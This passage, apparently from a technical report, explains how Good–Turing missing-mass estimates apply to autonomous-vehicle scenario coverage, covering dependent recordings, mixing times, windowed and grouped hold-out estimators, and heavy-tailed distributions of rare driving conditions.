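Observations that consist of very many measurements create a more serious difficulty. Maurer describes points scattered over a sphere of radius 1 in a space with a huge number of dimensions, where almost any two points are about 1.41 apart. Occasionally an observation falls exactly at the centre. With r = 1.2, a dataset without a central observation has missed nearly everything. Adding one reduces the missing mass to zero, because every point on the sphere is within 1.2 of the centre.

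The estimate tracks the missing mass, so it is right for each dataset, but an engineer who repeated the recording campaign could get the opposite answer. The answer cannot vary as much when only a few measurements describe each segment, and Maurer notes that real data often vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. An engineer would still be wise to compare segments by a few meaningful quantities rather than pixel by pixel.

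The engineer has to choose both r and the measure of distance, including how many metres of gap are equivalent to one metre per second of speed, or to a change from dry weather to rain. One way to give r a practical meaning is to have the vehicle raise an alarm whenever a situation is farther than r from all its data. The missing mass is then how often the alarm will sound.

### Recordings with several features

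A segment can contain rain, darkness and a trailer at once, and a partition has to treat each combination as a separate type. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, instead let each observation have any number of features. They estimate the expected number of new features in the next observation by dividing the number of features that appear in exactly one observation by the number of observations.

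This number can exceed 1. From the genomes of 20 Yoruba people, Ayed and colleagues estimated that the next person would have about 88 genetic variants not seen in the sample, with a 95% interval of 65 to 125. With 40 people, the estimate fell to 27.

For the small dataset of 20 segments, the features are the three manoeuvres, the two kinds of weather and the two kinds of lighting. Each appears at least three times, so the estimated number of new features is zero, while the estimated probability of a new combination was 25%. The lower figure is relevant only if a system that can handle rain, darkness and lane changes separately can also handle a lane change on a rainy night.

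The method assumes that features occur independently of one another, which is unrealistic for features such as rain and wet roads. The proof of the confidence interval depends on this assumption, but the average of the estimate doesn't, because each feature's expected contribution is the same whatever the others do. Suppose the engineer's 10,000 segments show 40 features, three of them only once. The estimate is one new feature in about 9 hours of driving, and the upper end of the 95% interval is one every half hour. If rare features tend to appear together, the interval may be too narrow.

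The engineer still has to decide what counts as a feature, and someone has to notice when a new one appears. Roßberg and colleagues make a similar objection to describing traffic scenarios with tags, because a fixed set of tags depends on expert knowledge and cannot be used to detect a scenario outside it.

### Which types are defensible?

The usual definitions of a scenario class don't specify how broad a class should be. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) gives "Heavy Rain" and "Left Turn at an Unsignalized Intersection" as examples. A left turn at such an intersection in heavy rain belongs to both classes, so they could serve as features but not as a partition.

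Car makers often use classification trees, which divide the possible inputs by one factor after another. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that the conditions in which an automated vehicle must work are too complex for trees. Even where a tree is adequate, the engineer has to decide when to stop branching.

A better reason to stop is that further branching would make no difference to the system. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the probability that a vehicle fails in a random scenario as

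θ = Σ θᵢ × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of type i and θᵢ is the share of that type in which the vehicle fails. Ideally, every θᵢ is either 0 or 1, so that the vehicle handles all of a type or none of it. One test per type is then enough, and θ is at most the total probability of the types that failed their test plus the missing mass. A low missing mass is then direct evidence about failures.

If situations within a type differ, the missing mass can be low even though the vehicle fails often. Zhao and colleagues point out that the situations causing a failure may all lie inside one type or be spread across many. Suppose 5% of driving belongs to one type, and the vehicle fails in 1% of that type's segments. The engineer has about 500 recordings of the type, so it adds nothing to the missing mass, but a car would still fail about once every five and a half hours.

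Splitting types can make them more uniform, but it also raises the missing mass. Once every type is uniform, further splitting only adds types that make no difference to the vehicle. The most defensible partition is therefore the coarsest one in which the system behaves the same way within each type.

An engineer can test the vehicle on all the recordings of a type and split the type if the results differ. By the rule of three, 300 independent recordings without a failure limit the failure rate within the type to about 1%, but 21 limit it only to 13%. A single recording cannot show any variation within a type. The rare types determine the estimate but have too few recordings for this test, so the engineer has to argue from knowledge of the system, as with the radar that cannot detect colour.

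Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a related criterion that doesn't require testing the system first. They make each type so small that the correct answer is the same throughout. In one example, they use points in a unit square, each with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, because the closest two points with different labels are about 0.004013 apart.

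Even if every input in a cell has the same correct answer, the system may not give that answer for all of them, so Dong and colleagues estimate the error rate within each cell by sampling. They do not know the correct answer for cells without data, so they take a vote among the model's predictions, assuming that the model does better than chance. What counts as an error in these cells therefore depends partly on the model being tested.

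The cell width also depends on the dataset. As data are added, the distance between the closest pair with different labels can shrink but not grow, so the cells may have to become smaller and more numerous. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. At the same width, three measurements would need about 16 million cells and ten about 10²⁴. Nearly every recording would then be a singleton, and most of the empty cells would never contain anything. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each picture into a few features. Which images count as similar then depends on what the network has learned, as in the learned catalogues of highD.

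Maurer derives a distance from how much error the user can tolerate. Suppose that a model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is, is zero on every recorded observation and that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. The loss can then exceed a tolerated level s only at points farther than √(2s/β) from all the data. With r set to that distance, the missing mass is an upper limit on how often the loss exceeds s. The method requires a justified value for β, which is hard to obtain for a complex model, and it doesn't apply to a model that makes errors on its recorded data.

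When two partitions both seem reasonable and one refines the other, the engineer can report the upper limit for the finer one, since the missing mass of the coarser one cannot be higher. If neither refines the other, the engineer should report both results. A partition based on how the system behaves applies only to the version tested. After a software update, the vehicle may react differently to two situations it used to treat alike, and the engineer may have to split that type and count the singletons again.

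## What goes wrong when the recordings are not independent?

Sensors record continuously, and neighbouring moments usually show the same thing. If the engineer cuts the same 28 hours into single frames instead of ten-second segments, at ten frames a second, the dataset has a million entries, and a type that occurred in one segment appears 100 times. No type now appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 0.12% to zero. But the car has recorded nothing new, and a random frame from future driving is as likely as before to show an unseen type.

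The confidence limits fail too. With no singletons among a million frames, the Poisson interval puts the missing mass at no more than 0.0004%. If the engineer splits the frames randomly in half, each half gets about 50 frames from every segment. The second half then contains nothing new, and the rule of three limits the missing mass to 0.0006%, but this limit also fails because the frames are not independent.

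When the engineer holds out one frame, 99 nearly identical frames from the same segment stay in the dataset, so the held-out frame never looks new.

### Markov chains and mixing times

A Markov chain is a simple model of such a stream. It moves between states, here the condition types, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In the long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares are its stationary distribution. The missing mass is now the total stationary probability of the unseen types, which is their share of driving in the long run. It no longer equals the probability that the next segment will be of a new type, because that segment will probably resemble the last one.

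The mixing time measures how long the chain's starting state keeps affecting where it is likely to be. It is the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. One has to wait roughly this long for an observation that behaves like an independent draw (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*).

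*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) uses a "sticky" chain to show how large Good–Turing's error can be. At each step, the chain stays in its current state with probability 1 − p and otherwise draws a state from the stationary distribution. Its mixing time is between 1/(2p) and 2/p. If there are far more states than observations and all states are equally likely, the chain visits few of them, because it makes only about np draws in n steps. The expected missing mass is then at least 3/4 for p up to 1/4.

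An observation can be a singleton only if it differs from the one before, which happens with probability at most p. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore at most p on average, and its expected error is at least 1/2. This error does not shrink with longer recordings if the number of states grows in proportion to the recording's length. If the number of states were fixed, a long enough recording would include them all.

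If driving conditions followed a sticky chain and lasted ten minutes on average, p would be 1/60 per segment. The mixing time would be about 83 segments, or 14 minutes. The effective sample size, which is n divided by the mixing time, would be about 120 instead of 10,000.

### Holding out a window

Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by holding out each observation together with its neighbours. The engineer chooses a window length τ. She takes one observation, sets aside everything fewer than τ steps before or after it, and looks for its type in the rest of the recording. If the type does not occur there, the observation counts as new. She repeats this for every observation, and the estimate is the share that count as new. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

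With τ = 100, the window for any of the million frames covers the whole segment containing that frame. All 1,200 frames from the 12 types that each appear in only one segment then count as new, and the estimate returns to 0.12%.

The segments may also depend on one another. If the car recorded them consecutively, each of the five types seen twice could come from a single 20-second encounter. With τ = 2, their ten segments would also count as new, and the estimate would rise to 0.22%. If every type seen three or four times also came from one encounter, τ = 4 would raise the estimate to 0.42%. The frequency counts are the same in all these cases, so the engineer needs the order of the recordings to tell them apart.

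A longer window can only raise the estimate, and a window as long as the recording always gives 100%. A window that is too short leaves related observations in the comparison, while one that is too long throws away useful data. Pananjady and colleagues proved that the mean squared error is at most a constant times τ/n if the window is long enough for the dependence to fade. The best choice is about the mixing time multiplied by ln(n/mixing time), which gives a squared error of order

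(mixing time / n) × ln(n / mixing time)

In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. For the sticky driving example, the window would be about 400 segments, or 66 minutes. Ignoring the unknown constant, the typical error in the worst case would be 20 percentage points, so the theorem gives little reason to trust an estimate of 0.12%.

### Simulated chains and real text

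Pananjady and colleagues tested the method on chains with 1.2 times as many equally likely states as observations. For independent data, the ordinary estimate was best, but longer windows were only slightly worse. For a chain that stayed in the same state half the time, more data did not reduce the error with windows of up to four steps, but steadily reduced it with a window of eight. The best window was 4 steps for chains that stayed in the same state 10% of the time, 16 steps for 50% and 64 steps for 90%.

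They also tried choosing the window from the data. They measured how much of the last third of a recording does not appear in the first third, then picked the shortest window whose estimate from the first third roughly matches that measurement. This worked well except on very sticky chains, which needed much longer recordings. The theorem does not cover a window chosen this way.

Ordinary text was much easier. As excerpts from Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* grew from 600 to 19,200 words, the true missing mass fell from about 45% to 10%, and every window length tested gave similar errors. *How good is Good-Turing for Markov samples?* (Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman, 2021) likewise found that the ordinary estimate improved with more data on chains built from newspaper articles and another Dickens novel. These results do not show that the ordinary estimate is safe for sensor data, because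 a word seldom follows itself directly, whereas a driving condition usually does. Dependence may matter even in text. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports inaccurate Good–Turing estimates for sequences of two and three words, and suggests that this is because successive sequences are not independent.

Chandra and colleagues also built a chain for which no reasonable window gives an accurate estimate. Its states are split into two halves, and at each step it crosses to the other half with probability β/2. With β = 1/n, where n is the number of steps in the recording, about 61% of recordings never leave the half where they start. Such a recording misses about 19% of its own half, and Good–Turing estimates the missing mass at 19%. The true missing mass is about 59%, because the recording also lacks the entire other half. In their simulations, the error stayed the same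 however long the recordings were. The mixing time of this chain is comparable to the length of the recording, and Pananjady and colleagues point out that reliable estimation is then impossible. An engineer whose car records only one of two cities has the same problem.

### Types seen any number of times

An engineer may also want the total probability of the types seen once, twice or ten times, for instance to learn how much driving has little training data. In *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025) extended the windowed method to every such total. To estimate the probability of the types seen k times, they count the observations whose type appears exactly k times outside the window. For types with many recordings, they use the raw frequencies instead. They then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With 10,000 segments, their rule switches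 to raw frequencies above 20 recordings, so the engineer would use the windowed method for the 23 rare types and raw frequencies for the 37 common ones.

The proof covers more than Markov chains, because it requires only that the dependence between past and future falls exponentially as the gap between them grows. It also applies to some processes driven by a hidden state, such as weather that the sensors do not record directly, and to processes that randomly duplicate observations, much as a camera does.

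The total error across all the counts shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors, and grows with the square root of the mixing time. Halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. For 10,000 independent segments, n^(−1/6) is 0.22, so this guarantee is too weak to help the engineer.

For the missing mass alone, Nakul and colleagues proved that the error is smaller when types with few recordings have little total probability, as in the engineer's dataset. With a window of four segments, and leaving out the unknown constants in both theorems, the earlier theorem gives a typical error of 2 percentage points and the newer one gives about 0.3.

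### Thinning the recordings

A simpler remedy is to keep only every s-th observation and apply the ordinary formula. *On the application of Good-Turing statistics to quantify convergence of biomolecular simulations* (Koukos and Glykos, 2013) used this method on simulations of moving proteins to estimate the probability of a structure unlike any the simulation had produced so far. Without this thinning, the estimate depended on how often the simulation saved a frame.

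To choose s, they measure the largest difference between successive remaining frames, which grows with s as long as neighbouring frames are related, then levels off. They use the largest difference instead of the average because two frames can also look alike when the protein is stable, just as two unrelated driving frames can both show an empty motorway. After thinning, they repeat the estimate for each of the s possible starting frames and average the results.

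In one simulation of 4.4 microseconds with about 9,200 frames, s = 2 was enough. The first 0.8 microseconds, saved as 10,000 frames, needed s = 30. If the differences never level off, the program gives no probabilities and reports that the simulation is too short. Software for driving data should do the same.

Tsampazi and Glykos (2026), in *Quantifying the uncertainty of molecular dynamics simulations*, call the choice of s probably the weakest step of the method. In one of their examples, the differences seemed to level off at about 110 frames and again at about 230, because the protein moved on more than one timescale. Their program uses the longest timescale, which is usually safest because it avoids understating what the simulation has missed. Driving involves an even wider range of timescales, since a cut-in lasts seconds, a shower may last an hour and snow can lie for weeks.

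Thinning also discards brief events. If the engineer keeps one frame in 100, a one-second event has a 90% chance of disappearing from the dataset. The estimate then applies to the thinned data, which miss more of the world than the full recordings do. The windowed method avoids this loss because it uses every frame.

### Counting by drive

Recordings come in natural groups, such as drives or cities, and the engineer can hold out a whole group at a time. Suppose the 10,000 segments come from 50 drives of equal length, ten in each of five cities. Eighteen types each occur in only one drive: the 12 singletons, the five types seen twice and one type seen three times. Together they make up 25 segments.

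If the engineer counts each type once per drive, 18 types are singletons. A new drive should therefore contain 18/50, or 0.36, new types on average, or about one every hour and a half of driving. This calculation uses Ayed and colleagues' formula for recordings with several features, treating each drive as a recording and the types as its features. To estimate the share of driving time that is new, the engineer instead divides the 25 segments by 10,000 and gets 0.25%.

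Suppose also that each of the 23 rare types occurs in only one city, as do two common types with a total of 108 segments, perhaps because only one of the cities has trams. Holding out one city at a time then gives an estimate of 150/10,000, or 1.5%.

| Held out | Estimated missing mass | Where the next observation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0% | the same few seconds |
| One segment | 0.12% | the same drives |
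| One drive | 0.25% | a new drive in the same cities |
| One city | 1.5% | a new city |

The last estimate is more than ten times the estimate for segments, although all four come from the same recordings. The engineer should hold out the kind of group that will be new when the vehicle goes into service.

Whole drives are also the right unit for measuring uncertainty. The engineer can randomly split the 50 drives into two halves and check whether the 25 test drives contain any type missing from the other 25. If they contain none, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a future drive meets a new type is 11%, or about one in nine. This limit is much weaker than the 0.0006% from splitting frames, but it is valid if the drives are independent. The usual bootstrap, which draws 50 drives at random with replacement, does not suit this problem because about a quarter of the drives would be drawn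 more than once, and a type confined to one of them would appear to occur in several.

To check whether a drive is a long enough unit, the engineer can use blocking analysis, described in *Structure-Based Experimental Datasets for Benchmarking Protein Simulation Force Fields*. The method cuts a recording into blocks and recalculates the standard error of an average as the blocks get longer. If the standard error is still rising when each block is a whole drive, drives from the same day or place are probably related.

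### Drivers, routes and cities

Recordings from cars with the same sensors on the same commuter route will miss the same things, as will recordings from one driver who avoids motorways or a campaign that runs only in summer. More hours from such a group show more of what it contains but little about other groups. When estimating what a new city will bring, the effective sample size is the number of cities, here five. Even if the engineer tested the catalogue on five further cities and found nothing new, the 95% upper limit on the share of cities with something new would be 45%. That limit also assumes the cities were chosen at random, but companies tend to choose them for convenience.

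*Molecular dynamics simulations on the Tre1 G protein-coupled receptor* cites a rule of thumb that estimates from fewer than 20 independent samples are unreliable. By that standard, 50 unrelated drives are enough for a rough estimate, but five cities are too few.

The groups also overlap. If one driver used one car all winter, the engineer cannot tell whether an unusual type comes from the driver, the car or the season. A year of recordings contains only one winter, so if the engineer holds it out, there is no other winter to compare it with. The next winter may also differ if the probabilities change over time.

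The definition in *Blind-Spot Mass* assumes independent samples, but the paper's PAMAP2 motion-sensor windows amount to about an hour of activity by two people, so the effective sample size for learning how a third person moves is two. The overlap between windows can also distort the accuracy test, which trained on 70% of the windows and tested on the other 30%. If the researchers split the windows at random, about nine in ten test windows shared half their data with a training window.

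### When nobody knows the mixing time

To choose a window with a guarantee, the engineer has to know how quickly dependence fades, and usually has to estimate this from the recordings alone. Hsu and colleagues proved that, even for a chain with only two states, no method can reliably estimate how fast it mixes from fewer than about 1/(4π) observations, where π is the probability of the rarer state. If π is one in a million, the minimum is about 250,000 segments. A recording that never enters the rare state gives no information about how long the chain would stay there.

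Some chains with many states must visit every state repeatedly before any method can estimate their mixing time accurately. For chains that behave the same forwards and backwards in time, Hsu and colleagues constructed a confidence interval that needs only one continuous recording and no prior knowledge of the chain's probabilities. But their basic estimator fails when a state never appears in the recording, which an engineer estimating the missing mass expects to happen. By convention, the estimator then treats the chain as if it never mixed.

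The average mixing time is a less demanding quantity. It weights each starting state by its stationary probability, so rare states that trap the chain matter less. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) constructs an interval for it from a single recording, if the recording is long enough. In *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, Nathan A. (2026) established nearly matching lower limits on the data required, so there is little room for a method that needs much less.

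The average version fits the theorem of Nakul and colleagues, which also measures dependence over typical stretches of the process instead of from the worst starting state. But their sharper bound for the missing mass requires a window long enough that the dependence beyond it is below 1/n². For 10,000 segments that is one part in a hundred million, which is far too small to measure directly, so the engineer would have to assume that the decay seen at short gaps continues at long ones.

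The engineer can calculate the windowed estimate for windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 segments and so on. If the estimate levels off well before the window reaches the length of a drive, the engineer has some reason to trust it. If it keeps rising, holding out whole drives or cities is safer. Neither check can detect a condition that lasts for months and that the car never drove in.

Changing how the recordings are planned would help more than any formula. Hsu and colleagues note that the mixing time is much easier to measure when one can restart the chain from a chosen state. A fleet can do something similar by starting many short drives at randomly chosen places and times. Fifty such drives would give the engineer fifty nearly independent samples, whereas one car driving continuously for the same total of 28 hours might record only a single weather front.

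## Do the estimates fail when the distribution has a heavy tail?

Mathematicians have proved that, for independent segments, the Good–Turing estimate is more accurate in relative terms when there are many rare condition types, and that it fails when there are few. An engineer with fifty independent drives may expect nearly the opposite, because a few singletons seem a poor basis for estimating how probable the remaining types are if driving contains an enormous number of rare ones.

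### Power laws and geometric distributions

Number the types from the most probable to the least, x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a power law, the probability of type x is proportional to

x^(−1/α)

where α is between 0 and 1, and a larger α means a heavier tail. With α = 0.5, the probability is proportional to 1/x², so the hundredth type is 10,000 times less probable than the first. In a geometric distribution, each type is a fixed fraction as probable as the one before. If that fraction is one half, the hundredth type is about 6 × 10²⁹ times less probable than the first.

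Most singletons in a dataset of n segments have a probability near 1/n. A power law has many such types, and their number grows with n. The halving distribution has only a few at any n, although which types they are changes as n grows. The table shows the expected number of singletons for both distributions and for one in between. It also shows the standard error of the Good–Turing estimate as a share of the missing mass, calculated with the formula given earlier.

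| Probability of type x proportional to | Singletons, n = 10,000 | Singletons, n = 1,000,000 | Relative error, n = 10,000 | Relative error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (power law, α = 0.5) | 69 | 691 | 15% | 5% |
| 2^(−√x) (in between) | 35 | 54 | 23% | 19% |
| 2^(−x) (geometric) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 118% | 118% |

*Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012) proves that for power laws the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass converges to 1 as the data grow. The proof also covers tails that differ from an exact power law by a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm. The paper also shows that for geometric distributions that fall steeply enough, the estimate is zero in a fixed share of datasets, however large the datasets become, although the true missing mass is never zero. In the halving distribution, about 19% of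 datasets have no singletons, whether they contain 10,000 segments or a million.

The heavier the tail, the faster the relative error shrinks. In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), Ayed, Battiston and colleagues showed that it falls as n^(−α/2). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at α = 0.5 but only about six times as much at α = 0.8. They also proved that no estimator can achieve a faster rate on every power law, and that Good–Turing achieves this rate without needing the value of α. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) extends the result to recordings that can show several features at once.

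The additive error gives the opposite ranking. With 10,000 segments, the missing mass is 0.69% for the power law in the table and 0.014% for the geometric distribution, and the estimates have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.017 percentage points. The error for the geometric distribution is about a sixth as large, but its estimate still can't distinguish a missing mass of 0.005% from one of 0.03%.

### No estimator works for every distribution

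Good–Turing fails on geometric distributions, and no other formula can work for every distribution at a fixed sample size. In *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, Stefano Favaro and Zacharie Naulet describe a world with one very common type and one very rare one. Whether the rare type has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion, almost every dataset of 10,000 segments contains only the common type. From such a dataset, any formula gives the same estimate in both cases, although the missing masses differ by a factor of 1,000.

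More data would eventually solve that problem, because a large enough dataset contains the rare type. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves the stronger result that for every estimator, there is a single distribution on which the relative error does not go to zero, no matter how much data one collects.

Their proof starts from the halving distribution. It leaves the first type unchanged and splits each later type into a pair, with one member getting a quarter of its probability and the other getting three quarters. Varying the order within each pair produces a family of distributions.

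Consider two worlds that agree on the first nine pairs and differ on the tenth, which has a total probability of 1/2,048, or 4/8,192. In world A, the first member of the pair has a probability of 1/8,192 and the second 3/8,192. In world B, these are reversed. Suppose an engineer records 6,656 segments, one of the sample sizes in the proof, and finds the first type, all of the first nine pairs and the first member of the tenth, but nothing beyond. The unseen types are then the second member of the tenth pair and all the later pairs, which together have a probability of 4/8,192. The missing mass is

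- in world A, 3/8,192 + 4/8,192 = 7/8,192, or 0.085%
- in world B, 1/8,192 + 4/8,192 = 5/8,192, or 0.061%

The ratio is 7/5. Mossel and Ohannessian then draw samples from the two worlds in pairs, using a technique called coupling, which makes the two samples match as often as possible without changing the probabilities within either world. In at least two of every 10,000 pairs, the samples are identical and have the pattern described above. An estimator uses only the sample, so for these pairs it must give the same answer for both worlds, and even the best single answer is wrong by a sixth in each.

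The estimator must therefore fail for at least one of the two orders. The proof uses that order for the tenth pair, then repeats the step for the eleventh pair at twice the sample size, and so on. These choices define one distribution on which the estimator keeps failing. The argument holds even if the statistician knows that the distribution belongs to this family.

The proof guarantees failure in only about one dataset in 10,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve the constants. Ayed and colleagues gave a simpler proof that also shows how ordinary the failure is. They draw the distribution itself at random using a Dirichlet process, which produces roughly geometric tails. In the simplest version, even someone who knew how the distribution was drawn would be equally uncertain about the missing mass whichever segments the dataset contained. With 10,000 segments, there is a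 5% chance that the missing mass is below 0.0005% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.03%.

None of this contradicts the additive guarantees, such as the typical error of at most 0.78 percentage points for 10,000 segments, because Worlds A and B differ by only 0.024 points. In such distributions the missing mass shrinks as 1/n, while the additive guarantee shrinks as 1/√n, so the guarantee always allows errors larger than the missing mass. An engineer can still give a useful upper limit. When there are no singletons, the Poisson interval's limit of 3.69/n remains approximately valid, but the engineer can't say how far below it the true missing mass is.

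An additional assumption can also make a light tail learnable. If an engineer knows that each type's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous type's, they can estimate that fraction from the common types and use it to calculate the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that this method's relative error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The method fails if the pattern changes among the types too rare to appear, as it does in their family of split pairs.

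Their theorem also applies to continuous measurements. For example, without an assumption about the tail, no method can reliably estimate, in relative terms, the probability that the next braking manoeuvre will be harder than any in the dataset.

### Tails in between

Good–Turing can work even when a distribution does not follow a power law. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts and the missing mass* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) studies distributions that fall faster than any power law but more slowly than a geometric one, such as the one in the middle row of the table. The relative error approaches zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit. In the middle row, though, a hundred times as much data reduces the error only from 23% to 19%.

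At the other extreme, the ratio of each type's probability to that of the type before it keeps shrinking. For large n, a dataset then almost always contains every type up to a certain point and none beyond it. The missing mass almost always takes one of two values, depending on whether one borderline type has appeared.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues also derived confidence limits that hold for every distribution. Their upper limit adds a margin to f1/n that depends on K, the number of recorded types:

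(√(6K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ)) / n

The margin of the lower limit depends on f1 + 2f2 instead, and the two limits hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For the engineer's 60 types and 95% confidence, the interval runs from zero to 0.74%. This upper limit is much tighter than the 2.9% and 9.3% from the earlier formulas, but looser than the 0.34% from the random split. Strictly, the interval applies when the number of segments is random and follows a Poisson distribution.

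The upper limit is loose here because K includes the 37 common types, which contribute almost nothing to the error. Under a power law, singletons make up a roughly constant share of all recorded types, so using K loosens the limit by only a constant factor. With lighter tails, that share keeps shrinking and the limit becomes looser.

### What a heavy tail costs

A heavy tail makes the missing mass easy to estimate but hard to reduce. The unseen types are mostly those with a probability below about 1/n. In a power law, the total probability of all types below a level z is proportional to z^(1−α). Setting z to 1/n shows that the missing mass shrinks as

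n^(−(1−α))

To reduce it tenfold, the engineer therefore needs 10^(1/(1−α)) times as much data. The table applies this formula to the estimate of 0.12% from nearly 28 hours of driving.

| α | Data needed for a tenfold reduction | Driving needed to reach 0.012% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 times | 500 hours |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2,800 hours |
| 0.8 | 100,000 times | 2.8 million hours |

At α = 0.8, a thousand cars would each have to drive for 2,800 hours, and another tenfold reduction in the missing mass would take 100,000 times as long. With a geometric distribution, it would take only ten times as much data.

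The number of recorded types also grows without limit under a power law, in proportion to n^α. Richness is infinite, so any finite estimate of it is wrong. Chao's lower bound remains valid but keeps rising as the sample grows. For the power law in the first table, it gives about 138 unseen types after 10,000 segments and 1,380 after a million. When the bound rises as fast as the list of known types, it is not a reliable estimate of what remains.

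### Can recordings confirm a power law?

The frequency counts provide several estimates of α. Ohannessian and Dahleh use the share of recorded types that are singletons. Ben-Hamou and colleagues generalise this to r times the number of types recorded exactly r times, divided by the number recorded at least r times. The engineer's data give:

| r | Types recorded exactly r times | Types recorded at least r times | Estimate of α |
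|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 48 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4 | 43 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 39 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 37 | 0 |

The first four estimates agree well, but a power law with α = 0.2 would also produce about ten types with 5 to 20 recordings. The dataset has none, which would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets drawn from that power law. A single power law therefore doesn't describe both the common and the rare types, even though the rare types alone look as if they follow one.

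The misfit does not rule out a power law among types too rare to appear, and no finite dataset could. Favaro and Naulet proved that for any distribution and any α, there is another distribution arbitrarily close to it whose tail follows a power law with that α. For example, the tail could consist of infinitely many types that together account for one segment in a billion. A dataset of 10,000 segments would almost never contain any of them.

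For the same reason, the engineer can't determine how much data is enough just by assuming a power-law tail. Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that the relative error eventually becomes small under this assumption, but the power law may begin only at probabilities far below 1/n. Favaro and Naulet showed that, even if α is known, no sample size guarantees a given relative accuracy for all distributions with such tails. They restored a guarantee by also limiting how far the distribution can depart from an exact power law at every level of probability, and proved that Good–Turing then achieves the best possible rate. But the constants in their guarantee are so large that it gives no useful bound for 10,000 segments from the 1/x² distribution.

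The engineer can at least check whether the number of singletons is growing. A random quarter of the dataset would contain about 7 singletons on average and a random half about 10.5, compared with 12 in the whole. The growth is slowing, but the engineer can't tell from the data whether the number will keep rising. The number of singletons matters more for this estimate than the type of distribution. With twelve singletons and five types seen twice, the relative standard error is 39%, so the estimate is much less precise than the one in the first row of the table of distributions.

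### Estimators that assume a power law

An engineer willing to assume a power law can estimate α first and then calculate the missing mass as α × K/n. If the estimate of α is the share of singletons, f1/K, the result is f1/n, which is the Good–Turing estimate. The result differs from Good–Turing only with another estimate of α. Using the highest value in the engineer's table, 0.28, would raise the estimated missing mass from 0.12% to 0.17%.

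Ohannessian and Dahleh suggest splitting the data into about √n blocks, estimating α in each and averaging the results. In their example, the average fluctuated much less than a single estimate from all the data. The engineer would have 100 blocks of 100 segments, and a type that appears once in a block typically has a probability near 1%. The average would therefore describe the common types, and the engineer would be applying their pattern to types a hundred times rarer, although the counts have already shown that the two groups don't follow the same law.

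The assumption is more helpful for types with a few recordings. Turing's formula estimates the total probability of the types seen four times from the number seen five times. The engineer has two types with four recordings each but none with five, so the estimate is zero. Ohannessian and Dahleh instead subtract α from each type's count. With α = 0.2, this gives the two types an estimated total probability of 2 × 3.8/10,000, or 0.076%. In a simulation with α = 0.75 and up to 10,000 observations, this estimator followed the true probability of the types seen twice more closely than Turing's formula did. Language-modelling software had long used the same kind of subtraction, called absolute discounting, as a rule of thumb.

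A power law also allows forecasts far beyond a doubling of the data. Ben-Hamou and colleagues predict that a dataset τ times as large will contain

f1 × (τ^α − 1)/α

new types. With α = 0.2, doubling the engineer's data would reveal 8.9 new types, almost the same as the 9 from the Good–Toulmin series. With a hundred times the data, the formula predicts 91 new types, whereas the curve that levels off at Chao's bound can never exceed 14.4. The recordings fit both forecasts about equally well at a doubling, so the difference between 14 and 91 comes almost entirely from the assumption.

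### Fixing surprises one at a time

Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, used two hypothetical worlds to explain why a heavy tail could limit what testing achieves. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would show each kind about ten times, and the developers could fix them all. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would barely improve the vehicle, which would still meet a surprise once every 1.01 million miles.

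*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) makes the general argument that developing a vehicle by driving it and fixing each failure may not work if surprises have a heavy tail.

The missing mass, measured per mile, is the rate of surprises that remains after the developers have fixed everything they found. In the second world, a billion miles would produce about 990 surprises of kinds seen only once. Good–Turing would estimate the remaining rate at 990 per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, with a standard error of about 3%. The estimate would be very accurate, even though the fixes had barely reduced the rate of surprises.

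Neither world follows a power law, because all the surprises within each one are equally probable. In a power law, the most common surprises appear first, so the early fixes help a great deal. Each further reduction in the rate of new surprises then takes more miles, but there is no fixed limit on how low the rate can go. If a billion miles had reduced new surprises to one every ten million miles, reaching one every 100 million would take 100 billion miles at α = 0.5 and 100 trillion at α = 0.8.

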